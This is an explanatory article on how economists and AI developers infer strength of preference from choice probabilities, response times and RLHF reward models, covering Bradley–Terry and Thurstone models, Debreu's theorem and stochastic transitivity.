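# Inferring Strength of Preference from Choice Probabilities, Response Times and Learned Reward Models

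## Ordinal and cardinal utility, and why noisy choices seem to measure strength

Strength of preference, also called preference intensity, is how much more a person values one option than another. Economists describe preferences with utilities, numbers that are higher for the options a person likes better. Strength of preference is the size of the difference between one person's utilities for two options. Researchers mostly infer utilities from choices, but a choice shows which option someone prefers, not by how much. People have tried to infer strength from how consistently a person chooses, how quickly they choose, and the scoring models that AI developers fit to large collections of human choices.

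### From an order to a common unit

Suppose a town will build a park, a library or a pool. One resident, Ana, always picks the park over the library, the library over the pool and the park over the pool. Utilities of 6, 4 and 1 fit her choices, but so do their squares, 36, 16 and 1, and any other numbers in the same order. The step from pool to library is bigger than the step from library to park in the original numbers (3 against 2) but smaller in the squares (15 against 20). Ana's choices among the three therefore can't show which of these two preferences is stronger. Utilities like these, which represent only the order of a person's preferences, are *ordinal*.

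*Cardinal* utilities contain more information, because their differences can be compared within one person. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If Ana's utilities are cardinal, tripling them to 18, 12 and 3 keeps the ratio of the larger gap to the smaller at 3 to 2, but squaring them changes it.

Neither kind of number lets us compare Ana's utility with anyone else's. A second resident, Ben, ranks the options in the opposite order, and the table adds up their invented utilities.

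| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Sum with Ana's numbers tripled | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| Sum with Ana's numbers squared | 37 | 20 | 6 |

The library has the higher unweighted sum of utilities. Tripling Ana's numbers changes no fact about her, but it gives the park the higher sum. Adding utilities therefore requires *interpersonal comparability*, which means that a unit of utility must have the same meaning for Ana as for Ben.

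The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines these distinctions exactly, by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. *Wᵢ* denotes the utilities of person *i*.

- With ordinal utilities and no comparability, one may replace each *Wᵢ* by any increasing transformation of it, a different one for each person.
- With cardinal utilities and no comparability, one may replace *Wᵢ* by *aᵢWᵢ + bᵢ*, where *aᵢ* is positive and both constants may differ between people.
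- With cardinal utilities and a common unit, the replacement is *aWᵢ + bᵢ*. Everyone shares the multiplier *a*, but each person may still have a different zero.

A statement is meaningful at a given level if it stays true under every change that the level allows. "The library gives the larger total" is meaningful only at the last of the three levels. Even that level is not enough for a rule that picks the option whose worst-off person does best. The lowest utilities in the table are 1, 4 and 1, so this rule chooses the library. But if ten is added to all of Ana's numbers, which a common unit permits, the rule chooses the pool. It requires comparable *levels* of utility, to identify who is worse off, and a common unit makes only differences comparable.

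Cardinal utilities alone do not solve the problem of combining people's interests. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Amartya Sen later showed that this impossibility remains when utilities are cardinal but cannot be compared between people. It disappears if either differences in utility or levels of utility can be compared between people.

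The kind of utility needed depends on the use. Bargaining solutions, which are formulas for selecting an agreement between parties with opposed interests, need cardinal utilities, though the best known, John Nash's, does not need a common unit. Utilitarian welfare sums need both cardinal utilities and a common unit. In a society of two, the sum ranks *x* above *y* when one person gains more from the move to *x* than the other loses, and that comparison is meaningless unless gains and losses share a unit (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999, *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*). Even a single decision-maker needs cardinal utilities when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that must choose between a risky action, usually good and occasionally catastrophic, and a safe but mediocre one. A slight preference for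 the good outcome over the mediocre one favors the safe action, while a strong preference might justify the risk.

Uncertainty also provides the classic way to measure cardinal utility, a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s. Ana is offered a choice between the library for certain and a gamble that yields the park with probability *p* and the pool otherwise. If she is indifferent at *p* = 0.6, the library's utility is 60% of the way from the pool's to the park's, which agrees with 6, 4 and 1 and with the tripled numbers but rules out the squares. The method assumes that she weighs outcomes by their probabilities, and it requires offering her gambles, whereas most records of choice contain only plain comparisons between two options.

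### Inconsistency as a measure

Unlike Ana, real people often give different answers when asked the same question on several occasions. This inconsistency may carry information about strength of preference that consistent choices lack. Someone who picks A over B 95% of the time seems to care more about the difference than someone who picks A 55% of the time.

The *random utility model* is the usual way to formalize this idea. Each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part, the noise, and each time the person picks the option with the higher total. The closer together the fixed parts are, the more often the noise reverses their order.

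Ana's numbers show how this could recover the sizes of her steps. Suppose, for simplicity, that the random part of the difference between two options is equally likely to fall anywhere from −5 to +5. She then picks the park over the library (a gap of 2) 70% of the time, the library over the pool (a gap of 3) 80% of the time, and the park over the pool (a gap of 5) always. With the squared utilities and the same noise, she would always choose the same way, because the smallest gap is 15. So the squares no longer fit her choices, as they did when she was perfectly consistent. The tripled numbers still fit if the noise is tripled too. Noisy choices therefore appear to reveal cardinal utilities, in a unit that depends on how noisy the person is.

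*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) traces the underlying regularity to experiments on perception, where people identify the brighter light or the louder sound more reliably when the difference is larger. J. F. Dashiell found the same pattern for favorite colors in 1937. In economics the standard reference is a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, whose subjects repeatedly accepted or declined bets. When a subject took a bet about half the time, Mosteller and Nogee inferred indifference and used it to estimate the utility of some amounts of money. They estimated the rest by drawing straight lines between these points. In the bets not used for these estimates, subjects did not always choose the alternative with the higher estimated utility, but they chose it more often as the difference in estimated utility grew.

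This inference, however, depends on an assumption about the noise, which nobody can observe directly. In the example above, the noise had the same spread for every pair. Without that requirement, Ana's squared utilities fit again: noise between −50 and +50 for park against library gives 70%, and noise between −25 and +25 for library against pool gives 80%. If the noise is lopsided, even the inferred order of preference can be wrong. Suppose that on seven days in ten a commuter finds cycling better than the bus by one unit, and on the three wet days she finds the bus better by five. She cycles 70% of the time, yet on average the bus is worth 0.8 units more to her. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues state that an analyst can learn nothing about preferences from choices without assumptions about how the noise is distributed, and can "learn" anything with suitable assumptions. They cite David Buschena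 and David Zilberman, who analyzed one set of choices between gambles twice. When the two assumed equal noise throughout, alternatives to expected utility, the theory that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, fit the data better. When they let the noise vary, no alternative improved on expected utility.

People may also waver between two options because they are hard to compare. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the example of health insurance plans that differ in monthly cost, provider network and covered services. A person may go back and forth between two such plans even though one is much better for her. Anyone who reads her hesitation as near-indifference will underestimate how much worse off the wrong plan would leave her.

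### Speed as a measure

Quick choices look like another sign of strong preference. People take longer over close comparisons than over easy ones, even when the question is as simple as which of two numbers is larger. Dashiell found the same pattern in preferences between colors, and later experiments found it in choices between gambles and between earlier and later payments. Oddly, this means people spend the most time on decisions where the least is at stake. The usual explanation is that a person has to discover how much better one option is, and small differences take longer to detect.

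Response times appeal to researchers because they are observable, whereas the noise in utility is not. But response times also vary for reasons unrelated to preference. Some people are slow at everything, and long texts take longer to read. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore trust the link between speed and strength mainly within homogeneous groups of answers, such as those from a single person.

### Choices as training data for language models

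The largest current use of such inferences is in AI. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. It exists because many qualities of a good answer, such as tact or clarity, are hard to define with rules, and because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses written by people. Next they have annotators compare several responses to the same prompt, and use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a single score. Finally they train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started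 with.

The reward model is a large-scale random utility model. It is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single score instead of predicting the next word. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' picks as probable as possible, generally under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a pick depends only on the difference between two scores. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, as it is for cardinal utility. For InstructGPT, an early language model trained with a reward model, OpenAI shifted the scores so that responses written by its labelers averaged zero (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

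These scores contain more information than the comparisons used to produce them. In one comparison that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset, two models were asked who is president of South Africa. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The comparison records only that the annotator preferred the second answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a comparison from ChatGPT in which the two responses have almost the same content. Choosing between them would produce the same kind of label. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "may hide intensity of preference" as the drawback of pairwise comparison in a table of data formats.

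Some labeling methods record more than a choice between two responses. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons, but it doesn't record how strongly the labeler preferred one response to another. Other developers ask annotators to grade each comparison, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. But Anthropic then reduced these grades to a choice of A or B before training the reward model, and Lambert notes that others have done the same. Any information about strength in such a model's scores must therefore come from the pattern of choices across many comparisons.

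RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside methods that reward answers a computer can check, such as solutions to math problems. Developers also have language models make many of the comparisons, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. Human comparisons are still used. Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

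### One person wavering or a population divided

So far, a percentage has described one person's choices, but in most data it is a share of answers from many people. Si observes that if 60% of answers favor A over B, every person may be choosing A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people may always choose A while the other 40% always choose B. Random utility models can accommodate either case, because economists use the random part sometimes for variation in an individual's choices and sometimes for unobserved differences between people. In the first case, everyone is fairly close to indifferent, but in the second, the 60% is only the share of people who prefer A, and the minority may care intensely.

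An experiment on snack foods by John Clithero shows how easily one can mistake differences between people for noise in one person's choices. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. These figures don't fit a single typical person whose choices are equally noisy for every pair. For that person, KitKat would lie far above M&M's and M&M's a little above fruit snacks, so KitKat should beat fruit snacks in over 84% of choices. Si constructs a population that yields all three figures even though each member always chooses consistently: 58% rank KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last, and the remaining 39% rank fruit snacks first, with 23% preferring KitKat to M&M's and 16% the reverse. In that population, the percentages contain no information about how strongly anyone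 prefers one snack to another.

To tell these interpretations apart, a researcher has to ask the same person the same question many times. Experimenters can rarely do that for every pair of options, so they pool answers from different people.

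## How choice probabilities are turned into utility differences

Suppose an experimenter has asked Ana about each pair many times. She picks the park over the library 70% of the time, the library over the pool 80% and the park over the pool 90%. The common formulas for turning these percentages into utility differences all depend on assumptions about noise.

### From discriminability to log-odds

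The method comes from research on perception. Since Gustav Fechner's work around 1860, psychologists have measured sensations, which nobody can observe, by how reliably people tell stimuli apart. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) cites the field's old adage that differences people notice equally often are equal, "unless noticed always or never". Applied to preferences, this means that if a person picks the better option equally often in two pairs of options, the utility differences within those pairs are equal.

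The adage shows which differences are equal but not how large they are. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a random utility model that gives their sizes. The noise in his model follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so the difference in utility between two options does too. If that difference has mean *d* and standard deviation *σ*, the person picks the first option with probability Φ(*d*/*σ*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. By this formula, Ana's 70% corresponds to a mean difference of 0.52 standard deviations and her 80% to 0.84.

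R. Duncan Luce began with a rule about choice. In Luce's 1959 model every option has a positive weight *v*, and people choose in proportion to the weights:

P(A over B) = *v*(A) / (*v*(A) + *v*(B))

The odds of choosing A over B are therefore *v*(A)/*v*(B). If utility is defined as the natural logarithm of the weight, the ratio becomes a difference:

ln [P / (1 − P)] = *u*(A) − *u*(B)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A.

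| Probability of choosing A | Odds | Log-odds, or utility difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 88% | 7.4 | 2 |
| 95% | 20 | 3 |

Each additional unit of utility difference raises the choice probability by less than the one before. The first unit adds 23 percentage points and the third only 7. Ana's choice probabilities of 70% and 80% become utility differences of 0.847 and 1.386. Their sum, 2.233, gives a predicted probability of 90.3% that she will pick the park over the pool, close to the 90% observed.

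The same formula follows from a random utility model in which each option's noise has a *Gumbel* distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. Gumbel noise falls below *x* with probability exp(−*e*^(−*x*)). Suppose A's fixed utility is *d* higher than B's. If A's noise happens to equal *x*, A wins whenever B's noise is below *x* + *d*, which has probability exp(−*e*^(−*x*)*e*^(−*d*)). Averaging over all values of *x*, and writing *t* for *e*^(−*x*), gives

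P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−*t*(1 + *e*^(−*d*))) d*t* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

This is the logistic curve, and solving it for *d* gives the log-odds formula again. The noise in each option is skewed, but the noise in the difference is symmetric because the two skews cancel.

The unit of measurement is the person's own noise, so if the noise is *b* times as large, *d*/*b* replaces *d* in the formula. This doesn't matter when comparing Ana's differences with one another, provided *b* is the same for all her choices. But Ben's *b* may differ from hers, so his differences may not be comparable with hers.

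The formula also does not specify where the randomness comes from. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions under which it describes the training data of reward models. Each response has a true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and each annotator always picks the response with the higher total. If the biases are independent Gumbel draws with the same scale, the Bradley–Terry model follows, and all the noise comes from disagreement between annotators.

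### Debreu's theorem

Thurstone's and Luce's formulas each commit the analyst to a particular curve. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gérard Debreu showed when choice probabilities yield cardinal utilities without such a commitment. Write P(a,b) for the probability of choosing *a* over *b*. The aim is a utility function *u* for which

P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when *u*(a) − *u*(b) ≥ *u*(c) − *u*(d)

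Economists call models of this kind *Fechnerian*: the probability depends only on the utility difference and rises with it. The main requirement is the *quadruple condition*:

if P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d), then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d)

In any Fechnerian model, if someone picks *a* over *b* at least as often as *c* over *d*, they must also pick *a* over *c* at least as often as *b* over *d*, because *u*(a) − *u*(b) ≥ *u*(c) − *u*(d) can be rearranged into *u*(a) − *u*(c) ≥ *u*(b) − *u*(d). For example, if Ana picks a park over a library 70% of the time and a pool over a car park 65% of the time, she must pick the park over the pool at least as often as the library over the car park.

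Debreu proved that the condition is also sufficient if the set of options is rich enough. Davidson and Marschak's statement of the theorem adds two requirements. The first is that if one option beats *a* with a probability above *q* and another with a probability below *q*, some option beats *a* with probability exactly *q*. The second is that P(x,z) varies continuously with P(x,y) and P(y,z). The resulting utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation (a change of zero and unit), so they are cardinal.

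With a rich enough set of options, an experimenter can measure utility differences without assuming a bell curve or any other shape for the noise. Between any two options *a* and *b* there is a midpoint *m* such that *a* is chosen over *m* as often as *m* is chosen over *b*, or P(a,m) = P(m,b). The utility difference between *a* and *m* therefore equals the difference between *m* and *b*. Repeatedly dividing each interval in this way produces a scale as fine as the experimenter wants.

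Three civic projects are far from a rich set. If the park has utility 1 and the pool 0, the library's utility is closer to the park's, because Ana chooses less consistently between park and library than between library and pool. But without a link function, any utility for the library between 0.5 and 1 fits her percentages. With a finite set of options, the quadruple condition may not even guarantee that a suitable *u* exists. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, gives the full condition for that case, provided no choice is certain. If the first members of any list of pairs are rematched with the second members, the utility differences keep the same total, so rematching must never lower some of the probabilities without raising any others.

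The theorem also requires probabilities, which an experimenter can only estimate by repeating questions. In Davidson and Marschak's pilot study, people offered the same pair of bets again almost always made the same choice, apparently because they remembered it. In the main experiment, Davidson and Marschak therefore never repeated a pair and tested only some consequences of the quadruple condition, known as stochastic transitivity conditions. But memory does not always make choices consistent. Strzalecki reports in *Stochastic Choice Theory* that people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices whether the trials are minutes or days apart.

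The adage's "always or never" rules out probabilities of 0 and 1. A person will always choose six cents over five and $5,000 over nothing, so both choices have probability 1. If these equal probabilities meant equal differences in utility, the extra cent would be worth as much as the $5,000.

Choice probabilities can violate the quadruple condition even when better options are always chosen more often over any given rival. *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2019) gives an example in which each option has a position between 0 and 1, and an option at *x* is chosen over one at a lower position *y* with probability ½ + ½*x*²(*x* − *y*). Suppose four options are at 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0. The first is chosen over the second 56.25% of the time, and the third is chosen over the fourth equally often. The quadruple condition then requires the first to be chosen over the third as often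 as the second is chosen over the fourth, but the probabilities are 75% and 83.5%, so no rescaling of the positions can make the choice probabilities a function of utility differences.

Even where Debreu's theorem applies, its utilities are unique only among functions whose differences put the choice probabilities in order. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, proves that if probabilities only have to rise with the utility of one option and fall with that of the other, any increasing transformation of the utilities fits equally well. In Luce's model, for example, four options with utilities *u* of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have weights *v* of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The three steps are equal in *u*, but in *v* the last step is more than seven times the first. Both scales reproduce every choice probability exactly, *u* through differences and *v* through ratios, so choices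 alone cannot show that strength of preference is a difference in *u* rather than in *v*.

### How the link function shapes the answer

Researchers rarely have data rich enough for Debreu's construction, so they usually pick a link function in advance. The table shows the utility differences that four kinds of symmetric noise imply for the same probabilities. Each row is scaled so that a 73.1% choice probability corresponds to a utility difference of 1. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped and often produces extreme values.

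| Noise in the difference | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (equally likely anywhere in a range) | 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Normal | 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Logistic | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Cauchy | 1 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 359 |

A 99.9% preference is about 6.9 times as strong as a 73% preference under a logistic link and about 5.0 times as strong under a normal one. If someone chooses A 99.9% of the time, noise reverses their preference once in a thousand choices. Large deviations are rarer on a normal curve than on a logistic one, so a smaller utility difference is enough to keep reversals that rare. They are much more common on a Cauchy curve, so the utility difference would have to be enormous.

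For moderate probabilities, the two usual link functions give nearly the same results. Ana's choice probabilities of 70% and 80% put the library 62% of the way from the pool to the park in utility under either one. However, estimates of very strong preferences depend mostly on the assumed tails of the noise distribution, where there is the least data.

The link can in principle be tested if the noise is the same for every pair. Luce showed that the logistic model holds exactly when cycles are equally likely in both directions. In Ana's case, the chance of picking park over library, library over pool and pool over park is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.056. The chance of the reverse cycle is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054, so the logistic model fits her choices well. But the normal model predicts 91.4% for park over pool, and reliably distinguishing that from the logistic model's 90.3% would take thousands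 of repetitions.

The predictions of the normal and logistic models differ more over a longer chain of options. If each of six options is chosen over the next 73.1% of the time, the normal model predicts that the last will be chosen over the first about once per thousand choices, and the logistic model predicts about seven times. To tell the models apart this way, an experimenter would need options with this spacing and a subject willing to answer the same question a thousand times without remembering the previous answers.

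Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best response only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true scores would work, and the Bradley–Terry model is one option among several. A reward model's success at picking good responses is therefore no evidence that the differences between its scores are the right size.

### What can be inferred without a noise distribution

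All four rows of the table assume that the noise is symmetric. Asymmetric noise is why the commuter usually cycles even though the bus is better for her on average. More generally, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the noise can have any shape, and a different shape for each pair of options, choice probabilities are not enough to determine which of two options has the higher mean utility. For example, if *x* is chosen over *y* 60% of the time, stretching the negative side of the distribution of *x*'s utility minus *y*'s can lower the mean difference by any amount without changing the 60%.

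Asymmetric noise can arise naturally when a person's attitude to risk varies. In one example, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. The utility of an amount *m* is *m*^*α*, where *α* describes the person's attitude to risk at the time and is uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 1.4. The lottery's utility minus the dollar's is 20^(*α*−1) − 1, which ranges from −0.83 at *α* = 0.4 to +2.31 at *α* = 1.4 and averages about +0.05. The person takes the dollar whenever *α* is below 1, which happens 60% of the time, even though the lottery has the higher mean utility. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would therefore wrongly infer that the dollar has the higher mean utility.

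The example assumes that the utility of $1 is 1 in every mood. We could just as well assume that the utility of $20 is 1 in every mood. The choices would be the same, but the sure dollar would now have the higher mean utility, about 0.096 against 0.05. Averaging a person's utility over moods requires a unit common to all the moods, just as adding Ana's utilities to Ben's requires a unit common to both people.

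Calling *x* preferred whenever a person picks it more than half the time avoids means, but such preferences can form a cycle. He and Natenzon mention the case of three equally likely rankings, *i*–*j*–*k*, *j*–*k*–*i* and *k*–*i*–*j*. The person then picks *i* over *j*, *j* over *k* and *k* over *i*, each with probability two-thirds.

How much an analyst can infer thus depends on how much she is willing to assume:

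- If the noise may take any form, a 60% share for *x* over *y* is compatible with either order.
- If the noise is symmetric, the 60% shows that *x* has the higher mean utility.
- If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, of whatever shape, a higher probability means a larger difference. The analyst can then rank options that nobody has compared directly. If *z* beats *x* less often than it beats *y*, *x* is better than *y*.
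- If she specifies the distribution as well, each probability becomes a number, such as 0.41 for 60% under the standard logistic curve.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can replace some of these assumptions. With choices alone, each step down the list requires an assumption about noise that we cannot confirm from the choice percentage for a single pair.

### Discriminability or intensity

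Those who treat the resulting numbers as strength of preference can point out that people judge stimuli more accurately when the stimuli differ more. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, though cautious, call this perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. Mosteller and Nogee's experiment is especially relevant because utilities derived from some bets helped predict how consistently people chose in others. That would be surprising if consistency had nothing to do with strength of preference.

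Davidson and Marschak worked out what full agreement between the two measures would require. If a person picks *a* over *b* more reliably than *c* over *d*, she should prefer a coin toss between *a* and *d* to a coin toss between *b* and *c*. For example, Ana picks the library over the pool (80%) more reliably than the park over the library (70%), so she should usually prefer the library for certain to a coin toss between the park and the pool. Her original utilities of 6, 4 and 1 imply the same preference, since the library's 4 exceeds the coin toss's average of 3.5. A test of this kind could show whether consistency and gambles measure the same thing.

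Ryan describes a 1998 study in which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden tested expected utility together with Fechnerian noise. The combination predicts that if an experimenter mixes each of two gambles with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, the probability of choosing one mixture over the other will not depend on what the third prospect is. The data firmly rejected this prediction. The economist John Hey suspects that the assumption about noise is wrong, while Loomes and Sugden are inclined to blame expected utility. The test cannot settle which is at fault, because it rejects only the combination. It does show that the agreement Mosteller and Nogee found is looser than the formulas require.

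Critics mainly object that choice probabilities measure how easily people can tell two options apart, which depends on more than the size of the difference, as with the health insurance plans. Perception experiments can show this directly because the true difference is known. He and Natenzon cite a study in which Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape but only 67% against the one with a different shape. The log-odds formula turns these percentages into differences of 1.73 and 0.71, although the difference in area was the same. With preferences, nobody can detect such an error by measuring the true difference in utility separately.

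Some theorists explicitly assume a connection between ease of comparison and intensity of preference. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) starts from three separate rankings: of options by preference, of pairs by intensity of preference, and of choice problems by ease of comparison. A "psychometric utility" is a single scale that represents all three, with intensity given by the utility difference and ease by the absolute size of that difference. If such a scale exists, choice probabilities can be used to find it. It may not exist, because two pairs with equal differences in utility may not be equally easy to compare. Data on ease alone cannot rule this out, so the assumption needs separate evidence about intensity, such as evidence from gambles.

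The difference between discriminability and intensity is clearest for someone like Ana, who always makes the same choice from the same options. She may still have strong and weak preferences, but *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the Fechnerian scale becomes immaterial when every choice is deterministic.

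## Stochastic transitivity: testing whether probabilities follow a single utility scale

The previous section's formulas assume that all options lie on one utility scale and that the noise is the same for every pair. Three options are enough to test these assumptions, without specifying a link function.

Suppose Ben picks the pool over the library 60% of the time and the library over the park 80% of the time. *Stochastic transitivity* is a family of conditions on how often he must then pick the pool over the park:

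- *Weak* stochastic transitivity requires at least 50%.
- *Moderate* stochastic transitivity requires more than 60%, the lower of his two percentages.
- *Strong* stochastic transitivity requires more than 80%, the higher of the two.

The conditions apply whenever someone picks *i* over *j* and *j* over *k* at least half the time. If either percentage is exactly 50%, the strong form only requires the percentage for *i* over *k* to be at least as high as the higher of the two. The moderate form also allows all three percentages to be equal. Ana's 70%, 80% and 90% satisfy every version.

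A single utility scale with constant noise implies strong stochastic transitivity. On Ben's scale the pool lies above the library and the library above the park, so the gap between the pool and the park is larger than either of the other two gaps. If the noise is the same for every pair, a larger gap means a higher probability of choosing the option with more utility. Ben must therefore pick the pool over the park more often than he picks the pool over the library or the library over the park.

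Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo proved in 1969 that strong transitivity holds exactly when the probability of picking *i* over *j* rises with the utility of *i* and falls with the utility of *j*, a property called *simple scalability*. Simple scalability is weaker than dependence on utility differences. For example, Ryan's four options at 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0 satisfy strong transitivity but violate the quadruple condition. A violation of strong transitivity therefore rules out the Bradley–Terry model and every other model with one scale and constant noise, but satisfying it isn't enough to show that utility differences determine the choices.

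### Options that are hard to compare

He and Natenzon retell an example from the statistician L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The store owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for minor improvements such as a bell. The child still can't decide between the second bicycle and the pony, but immediately picks the second bicycle over the first one.

If the child always picks the bicycle with a bell over the plain one, and picks the plain one over the pony 50% of the time, strong transitivity requires the child to always pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony. If the bell doesn't make the child more likely to choose the bicycle over the pony, a single utility scale with constant noise can't fit these choices, because the bell would have to be worth a lot to settle the choice between bicycles and almost nothing to make no difference against the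 pony.

Experiments show the same pattern. In Tversky and Russo's study of rectangles, people comparing the two with equal areas chose each one half the time. Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer offered 21 Caltech students a risky and a safe lottery, adjusted for each student until the two were about equally attractive. They then added a lottery slightly better than the safe one and another slightly worse. Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan played female túngara frogs mating calls that differed in speed and in a measure of attractiveness, and recorded which calls attracted them.

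| First, second and third option | First over second | Second over third | First over third | Strong transitivity requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger rectangle, similar shape, different shape | 85% | 50% | 67% | at least 85% |
| Improved safe lottery, safe lottery, risky lottery | 95% | 50% | 78% | at least 95% |
| Risky lottery, safe lottery, worsened safe lottery | 50% | 96% | 67% | at least 96% |
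| Frog calls B, A and C | 63% | 84% | 69% | more than 84% |

All four rows violate strong transitivity and satisfy moderate transitivity. A 1992 review that He and Natenzon cite found that people often satisfy the weak and moderate forms, with a few exceptions, but frequently violate the strong one.

### Dividing the utility difference by a distance

In 1976 the psychologist Henry Halff proposed a model that allows for such cases:

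P(*i* over *j*) = *F*([*u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*)] / *d*(*i*,*j*))

*F* is an increasing link function, symmetric around 50%. The new term *d*(*i*,*j*) measures how different the two options are. A large *d* moves the choice probability toward 50%, because very different options are harder to compare. *d* is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from *i* to *k* is never longer than the distance from *i* to *j* plus the distance from *j* to *k*.

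He and Natenzon proved that choice probabilities over a finite set of options fit this *moderate utility model* exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. The proof that the model implies moderate transitivity is short. The utility difference between *i* and *k* is the sum of the differences from *i* to *j* and from *j* to *k*, while the distance from *i* to *k* is at most the sum of the two distances. The ratio of utility difference to distance for *i* and *k* is therefore at least the summed differences divided by the summed distances. That fraction lies between the ratios for the other two pairs, so the probability of choosing *i* over *k* is at least the lower of the other two probabilities.

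Dropping the triangle inequality yields a model equivalent to weak transitivity, which excludes much less than moderate transitivity. Under weak transitivity, someone who picks *i* over *j* and *j* over *k* 95% of the time could pick *i* over *k* only 51% of the time. He and Natenzon measured the difference by counting the rankings of choice probabilities that each condition allows for a set of options. With three options, moderate transitivity allows four of the six rankings that weak transitivity allows, and with five options it allows fewer than one in 17.

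Random utility models can produce the distances without a separate concept of difficulty. In Thurstone's model, *d* is the standard deviation of the difference between two options' utilities. If the child's enthusiasm for cycling varies from day to day, the utilities of both bicycles rise and fall together, so the difference between them hardly varies, and adding a bell to one is enough to determine which the child chooses. The difference between a bicycle and the pony varies much more.

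Strong transitivity therefore requires more than random utility. Independent and identically distributed noise in each option is enough, because the noise in the difference then has the same distribution for every pair. Correlated noise can lead to violations. Some random utility models violate even weak transitivity, as in the earlier case of three equally likely rankings that produce a cycle of two-thirds majorities.

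A choice probability of 67% can reflect the same utility difference, and so the same strength of preference, as one of 85%. With the logistic curve as *F*, the rectangle percentages fit equal differences in area if rectangles of different shape are about 2.4 times as far apart as those of similar shape. If someone picks the better of two health insurance plans 85% of the time when the plans are similar and 67% of the time when they are not, she may lose just as much by choosing the wrong plan in both cases, but the log-odds formula would put the second loss at about 40% of the first.

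He and Natenzon call the whole ratio "strength of preference". Bargaining and welfare sums need its numerator, the utility difference, which the choices alone don't determine. Their proof numbers the options in order of preference and then finds distances that reproduce the probabilities. Other numbers in the same order would also work. Ana's percentages fit her original utilities of 6, 4 and 1 if the distances are 2.4 between park and library, 2.2 between library and pool and 2.3 between park and pool. They also fit the squares of those utilities, 36, 16 and 1, if the distances are 23.6, 10.8 and 15.9. Both sets of distances obey the triangle inequality. If the difficulty of comparison can vary without restriction, the utilities are therefore only ordinal, not cardinal.

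Choices do reveal something about the distances. If someone picks *i* over *j* more reliably than *i* over *k*, and also prefers *j* to *k*, then *i* must be closer to *j* than to *k*. In the lottery and frog experiments, the distances inferred this way have the same order as ordinary distances between the options' measured attributes. An analyst who trusts such attributes could use them to fix *d* and then solve for the utility differences, but this requires another assumption about how attributes affect difficulty.

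### Violations caused by differing tastes

The discussion above assumes that the percentages come from one person. Pooled data may violate strong transitivity simply because people have different preferences. The snack percentages from John Clithero's experiment violate it, perhaps because chocolate and fruit snacks are hard to compare, but Si showed that a population of perfectly consistent people can produce the same percentages.

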